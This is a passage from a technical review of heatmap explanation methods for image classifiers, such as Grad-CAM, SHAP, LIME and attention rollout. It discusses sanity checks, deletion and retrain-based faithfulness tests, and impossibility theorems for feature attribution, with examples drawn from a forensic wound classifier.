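Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up one value per region, only Shapley values, which SHAP uses, meet three conditions. The values plus a base value must equal the model's output. A missing region must get a value of zero. If the model changes so that a region contributes at least as much as before, that region's value must not fall. LIME has the same additive form, but its weights are chosen by rules of thumb, and its values may break the first or third condition. Kernel SHAP, one version of SHAP, is LIME's regression with different weights.

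SHAP values are usually impossible to calculate exactly, so SHAP relies on samples, as LIME does. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives LIME's default settings as 50 regions and 1,000 altered pictures. Fifty regions can be visible or hidden in about 10¹⁵ combinations.

The program must also choose what to put in place of a missing region. Ideally, it would average the classifier's score over everything that could plausibly be there, given the rest of the picture. Common approximations assume that the regions are independent of one another. Neighbouring patches of skin are not, so the classifier may score pictures unlike any real photograph.

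### Attention rollout

A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers, called a token. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others, in proportions given by the attention weights. An extra token gathers the information the network uses for the final classification.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, devised attention rollout to trace this mixing back to the input. They worked on language models, but others now apply the method to images. Each layer also adds its input to its output, so information can pass straight through. To allow for that, they average the table of attention weights W with the identity matrix I, which stands for each token keeping its own information. They then multiply the tables for all L layers:

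A = 0.5W + 0.5I

R = A(L) × … × A(2) × A(1)

For example, suppose the extra token takes 0.4 of its information from patch 1 in the second layer, and patch 1 takes 0.5 of its information from patch 2 in the first layer. This route gives patch 2 a value of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The multiplication sums the values of all such routes, and the extra token's row of R becomes the heatmap.

These formulas contain no class score, so a photograph has only one rollout map, which would be the same for "stabbing" and "gunshot". The method also leaves out much of what the layers compute. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because of their "many simplifying assumptions". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how information spreads through attention, and distinguishes this from how the network's internal states develop.

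Developers can use Grad-CAM on transformers that keep a spatial grid. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) applied it to Swin-Tiny, a network that sorted defect maps of semiconductor wafers. The inputs were 64 by 64 pixels, but the last grid was 2 by 2, so each heatmap contained only four numbers.

### Choices the user never sees

The final overlay also depends on several settings that a user would have no way of noticing.

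The choice of layer determines how much detail a Grad-CAM map can contain. DarkNet53 halves the width and height of its input five times, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would become a 7 by 7 grid. If the *DRDarkNet* developers used the last layer, each heatmap has 49 numbers for about 50,000 pixels. A wound a third as wide as the picture would span little more than two cells, which is hardly enough to tell its margin from its centre, although the developers say the heatmaps highlight wound margins. An earlier layer would give a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps from earlier layers distinguished less well between classes.

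The program then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph. It usually does this by interpolation, which produces the smooth, rounded blobs typical of Grad-CAM, so a colour boundary that seems to follow the edge of a wound may do so by accident. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020), changing the type of interpolation halved the size of a measured effect.

Methods that cover regions of an image must choose what to fill them with. Ribeiro and his co-authors used grey for LIME, while Lundberg and Lee describe LIME as using the average of neighbouring pixels. The 2019 work on generative models uses a network to generate a realistic replacement. None of these fills is neutral. A black patch on pale skin, for instance, might itself raise the score for burns. The fill also affects tests of heatmaps. When Jia and colleagues blurred regions instead of setting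 them to zero, their ranking of models and methods reversed.

To use LIME, someone also has to decide how to divide the picture into regions. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, compared different ways of doing this for a classifier of scanned documents. They ran LIME repeatedly on the same page and measured how well the rankings of the regions agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. One standard superpixel method scored 0.43 and another 0.79, while regions drawn around blocks of text scored 0.93.

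The researchers conclude that regions should match the structure of a document. They may be right, but agreement was even higher, at 0.98, with a plain 4 by 4 grid that ignores the text, and it fell as they added finer grids to the text blocks. Some of the improvement probably comes from having fewer regions to rank. The linear fit was mediocre throughout and explained 22% to 57% of the variation in the classifier's output on average, depending on the segmentation.

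Most overlays discard either the sign of the values or the negative values altogether. Simonyan's gradient maps use absolute values, so a pixel that would lower the score if it got brighter looks the same as one that would raise it. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, and LIME users often display only the positive patches. If part of a wound counted strongly against "gunshot", a Grad-CAM map for "gunshot" would leave it blank, just like irrelevant background.

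*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) describes a common way to scale a gradient map once it has been computed: take absolute values, add up the three colour channels, cap the result at the 99th percentile and rescale it to between 0 and 1. Grad-CAM maps are usually rescaled in a similar way. Because each map has its own scale, a region that adds 0.06 points to one score can look just as red as one that adds 6 points to another.

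Some programs also apply cut-offs. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) uses two, showing values below the lower one as 0 and values above the upper one as 1. With cut-offs at 0.4 and 0.6, values of 0.39 and 0.61 would appear at opposite ends of the scale.

The most common colour scale, jet, runs from blue through green to red. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) notes that its colours can interfere with those of the picture, and that unimportant regions stay visible and may draw the eye. The researchers tried blurring the unimportant regions instead. Colour interference is a serious problem for images of wounds, because pathologists need to see the colour of the tissue and a red overlay hides it.

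### Four methods, two simple scores

Even with all these settings fixed, the methods measure different things. Suppose a classifier responds to two marks on the skin, with strengths a and b, where 0 means the mark is absent. In the first case, either mark is enough for a full score, as in the saturation example with x = a + b = 2. In the second case, which Sundararajan and his co-authors use to compare their method with Shapley values, the classifier needs both marks. The score is 1 in both cases, and the table below shows how much credit each method gives to a and b.

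| Method | Either is enough: min(a + b, 1), with a = 1 and b = 1 | Both are needed: min(a, b), with a = 1 and b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 |
| SHAP | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The rows all differ, but none contains a mistake. When either mark is enough, removing one leaves the score unchanged, so occlusion gives both 0. When the classifier needs both, removing either one eliminates the score, so each gets full credit. The gradient gives b 0 because b is stronger than it needs to be, so weakening it slightly would not lower the score. If LIME fitted its linear model to all four combinations of the marks, its values would lie between those of occlusion and SHAP, depending on how heavily it weighted pictures close to the original. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer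 their own answer to the Shapley one when both marks are needed.

A developer who publishes a heatmap should therefore say which quantity it shows. Even then, the heatmap would not explain why the classifier produced its output. If it coloured the neck in a choking case, for example, the values there could be the same whatever the classifier had responded to in that area.

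## Does a heatmap show what the network used?

Testing a heatmap for faithfulness is difficult because nobody has an independent record of what the network used, so researchers have devised indirect tests. Some scramble the network and check whether the heatmap changes. Others delete the pixels the heatmap marks and check whether the network's answer changes. A few have built networks for which they know part of the correct heatmap in advance.

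### Scrambling the network

A heatmap that explains a trained network should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers, working block by block from the output back to the input until no learned weights were left. At each stage, they recomputed the heatmap for the same picture and compared it with the original. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

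They also tested whether heatmaps depend on the training labels. They shuffled the labels of handwritten digits, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new pictures. If its heatmaps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps cannot explain how the correctly trained network tells digits apart.

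Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient map that discards negative values at each ReLU step on the way back to the pixels, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map. When the researchers randomised the weights, the maps from both methods stayed almost the same, even after every learned weight had been replaced. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

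Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In one map, a bird's outline was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar, but the signs of the values became scrambled almost at once. The method multiplies each average slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the outline can remain visible even when the slopes are random. Many overlays drop the sign, which would hide the only clear change in the map.

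Grad-CAM also passed less clearly than the summary suggests. On the structural similarity index, one of several similarity measures used, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

A method that truly fails this test cannot explain what a network has learned, but passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. For example, a program that seeded a random number generator with the weights and coloured pixels at random would pass.

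### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a method can fail a sanity check because of the pictures used in the test. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. A network with random weights still responds more to the strokes than to the empty background, so its map marks the digit. The correct map for a trained network also marks the digit, so the two maps match without any fault in the method.

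Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the maps for a trained network and a random one should differ. In one task, each picture places two ImageNet photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always comes from one group of five classes, which includes espresso, and never from a second group, which includes baboon. A network trained on these pairs reached an accuracy of about 77%. Guided Backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network but both halves of the picture for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld present example maps and no average score, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the idea that the method's maps do not depend on the weights at all.

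Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with two tests that gave conflicting results. They used each heatmap method to pick the 30 most important regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and replaced those regions with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation had failed the randomisation test, but it identified influential regions much better than plain gradients or integrated gradients did.

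They offer two explanations. One is that the structural similarity index rewards noise. For two maps A and B, the index contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result in this test. Random noise therefore scores very well. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, so part of their success may have nothing to do with faithfulness.

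The other explanation is that scrambling the top of a network leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can, whatever its weights are. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of activations is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and both feed into a neuron with random weights. A theorem in the paper implies that when the strong group pushes the neuron up, the weak group pushes it up at least as much in at most about 3% of cases.

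Some networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should therefore hardly change, but it would score poorly on the test as a result.

They still accept the original idea that changing the weights should affect the explanation. They advise using the test only as a pass or fail, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest three possible changes to the test: measuring change only where the network responds to the picture, leaving out whatever passes through skip connections, or randomising from the bottom up, which would remove the strong activations first. They concede that the first two are hard to define for networks in general.

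These objections help defend Guided Backpropagation, which failed the test, more than Grad-CAM, which passed. They explain how a reasonable method might fail, but they don't make passing stronger evidence. For *DRDarkNet*, the 2018 result shows at most that Grad-CAM maps depend on the weights of DarkNet53.

### Deleting what the heatmap marks

A more direct test, called deletion, is to remove pixels a few per cent at a time, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and record the classifier's score after each step. An insertion test starts from an empty picture and restores the pixels in the same order. Researchers plot the scores from each test as a curve and measure the area under it. A good heatmap gives a small area for deletion, because the score falls early, and a large area for insertion.

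Here is an invented example of a deletion test with two heatmaps of the same photograph:

| Share of pixels deleted | Score with heatmap A | Score with heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Area under the curve | 0.25 | 0.55 |

A fall in the score after pixels are deleted is meant to show that heatmap A marks the pixels to which the score is most sensitive, but the fall may have another cause. The program has to replace the deleted pixels with something, and a photograph full of grey or black holes is unlike anything in the network's training data. The score may fall because the network has lost its evidence or because the picture has become so strange.

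Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their ImageNet classifier was right on 76.68% of intact pictures. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged pictures still contained most of the useful information, but the original network could not use it because such pictures were unfamiliar.

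The same problem can make a bad ranking look good. Hooker and colleagues built an artificial task with 16 input numbers, only four of which carried information about the answer. They then removed the numbers in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. The existing model's accuracy still fell quickly, as if the ranking had been right. Models retrained at each step lost no accuracy until the removals reached the informative numbers.

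A deletion test can still show that a classifier's score is more sensitive to the marked region than to other regions, at least for a particular method of filling in the deleted pixels. This requires comparing the result with random deletion and, for photographs centred on the wound, with deletion of a fixed central patch.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned their retraining experiment into a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The researcher computes a heatmap for every picture in the training and test sets, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the damaged pictures and measures its accuracy. If the heatmaps ranked the important pixels highest, the new network should do badly. The group tested 18 variants of heatmap methods on three large collections of photographs, removing between 10% and 90%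 of the pixels and training five networks each time.

Gradient maps, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels, and usually did worse. They also did not beat an edge detector. Two methods that average over noisy copies of the picture, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. The group did not test Grad-CAM. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, and found that it performed well.

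ROAR avoids unfamiliar pictures, but it tests a different network from the one that produced the heatmaps. Suppose a cause-of-death classifier relies on the colour of the sheet under the body because, in this mortuary, the colour happens to match the cause of death. A faithful heatmap marks the sheet. ROAR deletes the sheet, the new network learns to use the wounds instead, and accuracy hardly drops, so the faithful heatmap fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall when other pixels carry the same information, though they expect a sharp drop once all the pixels carrying it are removed.

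The retrained network can also learn from the shape of the holes. If a heatmap always marks the object, deleting the marked pixels leaves a hole in the shape of the object. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the outlines of the holes alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for full pictures. A heatmap method could therefore score poorly on ROAR because its maps follow the objects closely.

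Their solution is to fill the holes less conspicuously. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, plus a little noise. This made the results much more consistent. A good heatmap should do well whether the program removes the most important pixels first or the least important first. After retraining, the rankings of eight methods under the two orders had a correlation of −0.01 with a fixed colour as the fill and 0.61 with the new fill. Results with and without retraining also became similar, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining, which cut the computing time by about 99%. They call this version ROAD, for "remove and debias".

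Under either version, a heatmap's score can also improve without the map gaining any information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* by blurring finished heatmaps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, because the blurring program has access only to the map, but one kind of blur improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD.

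The reason is that neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can largely make up for the loss of scattered ones, whereas a large hole removes a whole part of the object. Song and colleagues showed this on photographs of birds without using any heatmap. When they deleted half the pixels at random, a retrained network classified 71% of the pictures correctly, compared with 28% when they deleted one random rectangle covering half the picture.

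This calls for caution about Grad-CAM's good results, because its maps consist of large smooth blobs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* raised the same suspicion and tested it by smoothing its own method's maps, which then scored about as well as Grad-CAM's. A good ROAR score shows that the marked regions contained information about the label that a new network could not easily find elsewhere, but it does not show that the original network used those regions.

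*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) responds to such disagreements with Meta-Rank, a benchmark that compares methods across several settings. Using several settings protects against a ranking that holds in only one, but not against a bias they all share.

### Networks with a known answer

The clearest evidence against Grad-CAM comes from a network that cannot use part of its input. Taimeskhanov and colleagues (2024) modified VGG16, a standard image classifier, by permanently zeroing all the weights connecting the lower part of its last feature maps to the rest of the network. As a result, the bottom 54 of the picture's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not affect the answer. The network still reached 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the restriction.

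The researchers then made 200 test pictures, each with one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the unusable bottom part. Half of the pictures combined two ImageNet photographs, and an image generator produced the other half. A faithful heatmap would leave the bottom of every picture blank.

The error is the square root of the sum of the squared heatmap values in the bottom strip, divided by the same quantity for the whole picture. A map with the same colour everywhere would score about 49%, the square root of the strip's 24% share of the picture. The table gives the average errors for Grad-CAM and four related methods, which combine the feature maps in other ways.

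| Method | Combined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Grad-CAM put less colour in the bottom strip than an even spread would, but it still marked an animal that could not have influenced the answer. Eigen-CAM did no better than an even spread. A pathologist looking at such a map could not tell which red areas had influenced the answer.

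Grad-CAM's averaging step causes this by applying a weight derived from the upper part of the picture to the lower part too. The researchers proved that this happens even in a simple network with random weights. If the network has more than 20 filters and cannot use the lower half of the picture, the expected Grad-CAM value in that half is positive wherever the picture is not black.

HiResCAM multiplies cell by cell, so it gives zero wherever the weights are zero. Despite its perfect score, its maps wrongly left out parts of the picture that the network could use. They left 61% of the picture blank, although only 24% was unusable, because the cells that the network could use also took in pixels from further down.

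This experiment provides evidence against Grad-CAM that the deletion tests cannot, because we know which parts of the image the network could not use. Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation test, so a method can depend on a network's weights and still mark regions that the network ignores. It is less certain how far this result extends to other networks. The modified network has several dense layers after its feature maps, whereas DarkNet53 ends in global average pooling, for which Grad-CAM's averaging step loses nothing. The experiment therefore does not show that the *DRDarkNet* heatmaps contain this error.

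### Faithfulness tests from 2026

More recent studies have applied these tests to working classifiers. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. They ran deletion tests on 116 scans and removed patches in four ways. Three of these replaced a patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patch from the transformer's attention calculation, so it needed no replacement. The table shows the areas under the deletion curves, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout is a version of attention rollout that includes the gradients of a class score.

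| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking depends on how patches are removed. The top two methods change places, but the differences between them are tiny and their 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the swap could be chance. The comparison with random deletion is more informative. With black patches, even the best method was barely distinguishable from random, probably because the patches disrupted the network wherever they were placed. With attention masking, the same method was far better than random. A researcher who tried only black patches could have concluded that none of these heatmaps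 was useful.

HiResCAM did clearly worse than Grad-CAM under attention masking, although it was the only method to leave the unusable strip blank in the modified VGG16. The two networks are very different, and that may fully explain the discrepancy. Grad-CAM may instead have scored better because its maps are more diffuse, just as blurred maps score better in ROAR. Either way, a good deletion score on one network does not show that a method is reliable in general.

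The heatmaps' appearance was a poor guide to these results. In the malignant case the researchers show, all the class-specific methods marked the lesion, but their deletion scores differed widely. The classifier was right on only 57% of scans, which limits its medical value but does not weaken the test of faithfulness.

Jia and colleagues found larger differences in their study of semiconductor wafers. When they set deleted pixels to zero, attention rollout on one transformer had a deletion area of 0.211, while Grad-CAM on three other networks scored between 0.432 and 0.525. They suggest that a heatmap is more faithful when it is based on the operations that route information through the network. But their ranking reversed when they blurred the pixels instead, so there is little evidence for a general rule.

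They also tried RISE, which hides random parts of the picture many times and gives more weight to pixels that were visible when the classifier's score was high. RISE scored about 0.1 on the deletion test for all four networks. It has an advantage because it measures almost the same thing as that test, but the result still shows that Grad-CAM missed many of the pixels to which these classifiers were most sensitive, at least when removed pixels were set to zero. Jia and colleagues recommend publishing heatmaps with their scores, the scores of a method such as RISE, and a description of how the pixels were removed, which seems a reasonable minimum.

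Developers can run such checks routinely. For example, in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network on photographs of 38 hand signs. To check whether it relied on the hand or the background, they drew Grad-CAM maps, ran deletion and insertion tests, and randomised the weights in stages, as Adebayo and colleagues had done. They report that these checks confirmed the predictions follow the signing hand.

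Together, these tests provide much better support than a few selected overlays. Randomisation can only rule out that the maps just traced the picture's edges, while deletion and insertion can show that the marked area affected the score.

Neither can show that the network will recognise signs made by people who were not in its training data. Ahmed and Syfullah tested this separately and found that accuracy was 96.37% when photographs of the same people could appear in both the training and test sets, but 85.18% when they kept six of the 36 signers out of training. A heatmap centred on the hand could not have revealed this weakness, because the same pixels show both the sign and the signer's hand.

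## Can any heatmap method be trusted on every model?

A heatmap method can do well in a deletion test on one network and badly on another. For several popular methods, researchers have proved that no mathematical guarantee can cover every model. Their theorems are about attributions, explanations that give each feature of the input a number. In a heatmap, those features are pixels or regions. The guarantees that the theorems rule out depend on the method, the range of possible models and what the user wants to know.

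### No better than a coin toss

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues consider a user who wants to know how a model's score would respond to a small change in one feature while the others stay the same. The user may ask whether the score would rise or fall, or whether it would change at all. The second question comes up when someone checks that a model ignores a feature such as a watermark on an X-ray.

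The main theorem in "Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the values it gives the features add up to the difference between the model's score for this input and its average score for a baseline. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

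A made-up example with a single feature, x, shows how completeness can mislead. The baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 1. Model A's score is x. Model B's score is 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that, so it rises to 1.5 and then falls. Both models score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a value of 1 in both. But increasing x from 1 to 1.1 raises A's score to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.9.

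Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen in models with many features too. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, there is a model that combines the two. The theorem follows from this. Take any rule for reading an attribution, such as "if the value is positive, the score rises". Among all the models whose score rises near the input, find the one on which the rule does worst, and call its chance of being right there the specificity. Call the same figure for models whose score falls the sensitivity. Then

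sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee more than a coin toss does.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about, which an all-black image normally does. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to contain certain piecewise linear functions, which neural networks of moderate size can represent. If the user knew that the model was linear, integrated gradients and SHAP would both give the right answer.

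This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often attributions mislead on networks that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five collections of tabular data and three of small images. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result is limited evidence against heatmaps, because each feature was a single pixel, and hardly anyone uses a heatmap to find out what one pixel does. The theorem also extends to groups of features, though.

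The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM's values do not generally add up to a difference in scores. It therefore doesn't apply to the heatmaps in *DRDarkNet*, but nobody has proved a general guarantee for Grad-CAM either. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients. They always give the correct answer to the second question for small enough changes, but the gradient alone doesn't show how small the changes must be.

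Later papers sometimes overstate the result. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but the theorem is about methods that have both.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on enough altered inputs to find out. Suppose a user asks whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the score by 1%, and knows that the score never changes faster than the feature does. By their formula, one random trial has a 40% chance of revealing such an effect, so five trials find it 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), without false alarms. With ten features, the chance per trial drops to about 1 in 10,000, and they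 estimate that the user needs roughly 20,000 trials to find the effect more than 90% of the time. For a patch of several thousand pixels, random changes would take far too many trials, so the user would have to test a few specific changes, such as a different sheet under the body.

### What an explanation rules out

A gradient is exact at one point, but it may be useless a short distance away. Consider two functions:

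f(x) = x

g(x) = x − 1000(x − 1)²

At x = 1, f and g both have a value of 1 and a gradient of 1. At x = 1.1, f gives 1.1 and g gives −8.9. Someone who knows only the value and the gradient at 1 cannot tell which function the model computes.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a general definition of an *informative* explanation. It starts with the set of models that the user considers possible. The model's output for one input rules out every model with a different output there, and the explanation rules out those that would have had a different explanation. The explanation is informative only if it leaves a set that is less complex than the one before it, which ruling out a few models may not achieve.

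Their measure, Rademacher complexity, captures how well a set of functions can fit random noise. Draw n inputs at random, label each one +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function in the set that best matches the labels. The complexity is the average quality of that match:

R = E[max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)]

Here σᵢ is the random label of input xᵢ, and E stands for the average over all draws and coin tosses.

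A perfectly faithful explanation can be uninformative by this definition. If a program "explained" a score of 0.9 for stabbing by repeating the score, the statement would be true of the model but rule out nothing new.

The table gives the main results. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different answer from the original, and a decision tree is a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions.

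| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at one point | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | A function with limited gradients that change slowly |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| A rule for a region, with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
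| A rule for a region, without exceptions | – | A decision tree of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | Any continuous function | A function with limited slope, if the user also learns its score |
| The nearest counterfactual | – | Any continuous function |

The proof for gradients shows why the negative results hold. It starts with the function that best fits the random labels and bends it very close to the explained input until its gradient there matches the explanation. If arbitrarily sharp bends are possible, the function can still fit all the labels, so the explanation has not reduced the complexity. SHAP values depend on much more of the model's behaviour, so bending the function in one place is not enough to match them. But a very deep decision tree is flexible enough to match the SHAP values and still fit the labels.

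The result changes if the user knows a limit on how fast the slope can change. If that limit is 2, the score at x = 1.1 must lie between 1.09 and 1.11, which excludes g, whose slope changes at a rate of 2,000. The developer doesn't have to establish such a limit for the whole model. Günther and colleagues prove that, for functions with bounded gradients, it is enough to certify how slowly the gradient changes within a stated distance of the input. The last row of the table works similarly. If a user knows the nearest input that gets a different answer, every closer input must get the original answer.

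Günther and colleagues set up their analysis for tabular data, such as a loan applicant's age and income. They write that the proofs also apply to images, but they do not study what the results imply for image classifiers or analyse Grad-CAM. They cite work showing that image classifiers can have low curvature and still be accurate, so an accurate image classifier could meet the conditions for informative gradients.

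One objection is that an explanation only needs to account for one decision, not show how the model treats other inputs. Günther and colleagues reply that practical methods all probe the model on other inputs anyway, so the results should narrow down what the model could be. This is a fair reply for a user who wants to check or contest a decision, because that means asking what would have happened if something had been different.

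A more serious limitation is that the definition measures knowledge of the function rather than understanding. For an engineer who has every weight of a network, only one model is possible, so no explanation could count as informative, however little the engineer understands. The definition also gives only a yes or no, so an explanation that counts as informative may reveal very little. The theorems are most useful to an outsider who receives only a heatmap. Unless the developer adds a guarantee about the model or the neighbourhood, the outsider can conclude almost nothing about how the classifier would treat a slightly different photograph.

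### Incomplete does not mean false

A much shorter argument seems to rule out faithful explanations altogether. In the 2019 version of *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong" because an explanation completely faithful to the original model would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. *Advancements, challenges, and prospects of explainable AI in sleep disordered breathing*, a medical review from 2026, repeats the claim that a post-hoc explanation can never, by definition, be fully accurate.

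The argument works for the kind of explanation Rudin has in mind, a second model meant to reproduce the first one's answers. If the two are not identical, they differ on some input, and the second model is wrong there. She adds that a second model that matches the first 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know when.

But many explanations make a smaller claim. In the modified VGG16 network that Taimeskhanov and colleagues built, nothing in the bottom 54 rows of a picture can affect the answer. That statement is true, even though it leaves out nearly everything about the network. Günther and colleagues' rules without exceptions are similar, because it can be true that every input in a region gets the same answer even when the model is far too large for anyone to follow. *No silver bullet* reports that, for decision trees, programs can efficiently compute explanations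 that are both correct and free of redundant conditions. Rudin's argument therefore proves that an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, but not that what remains is false.

Rudin uses her example of the husky and the flute to make a separate point, that a heatmap may still leave out exactly what the user needs. This is the more damaging objection to heatmaps.

Some post-hoc explanations are formally connected to the model they explain. Integrated gradients, for instance, is a formula applied to the model itself. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, therefore goes too far in arguing, mainly about language models, that post-hoc explanations have no such connection, which is a stronger claim than Rudin's. The problem with integrated gradients is that the result may not answer the user's question.

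### When methods disagree

Users often find out about these limits when two methods explain the same answer differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. The interviewees counted it as a disagreement when methods picked out different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the answer. They did not count differences in the raw numbers, which 24 of the 25 considered impossible to compare.

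Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement between six methods, not including Grad-CAM. For images, they used a ResNet-18 network trained on ImageNet. LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the regions of a picture very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the picture, had a correlation of 0.001.

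Both figures need qualification. LIME and Kernel SHAP fit the same kind of linear model and used the same regions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The gradient methods ranked individual pixels, and two maps that highlight the same wound could rank its thousands of pixels quite differently. Even so, a correlation of almost zero means that one method's pixel ranking was no use for predicting the other's.

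The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

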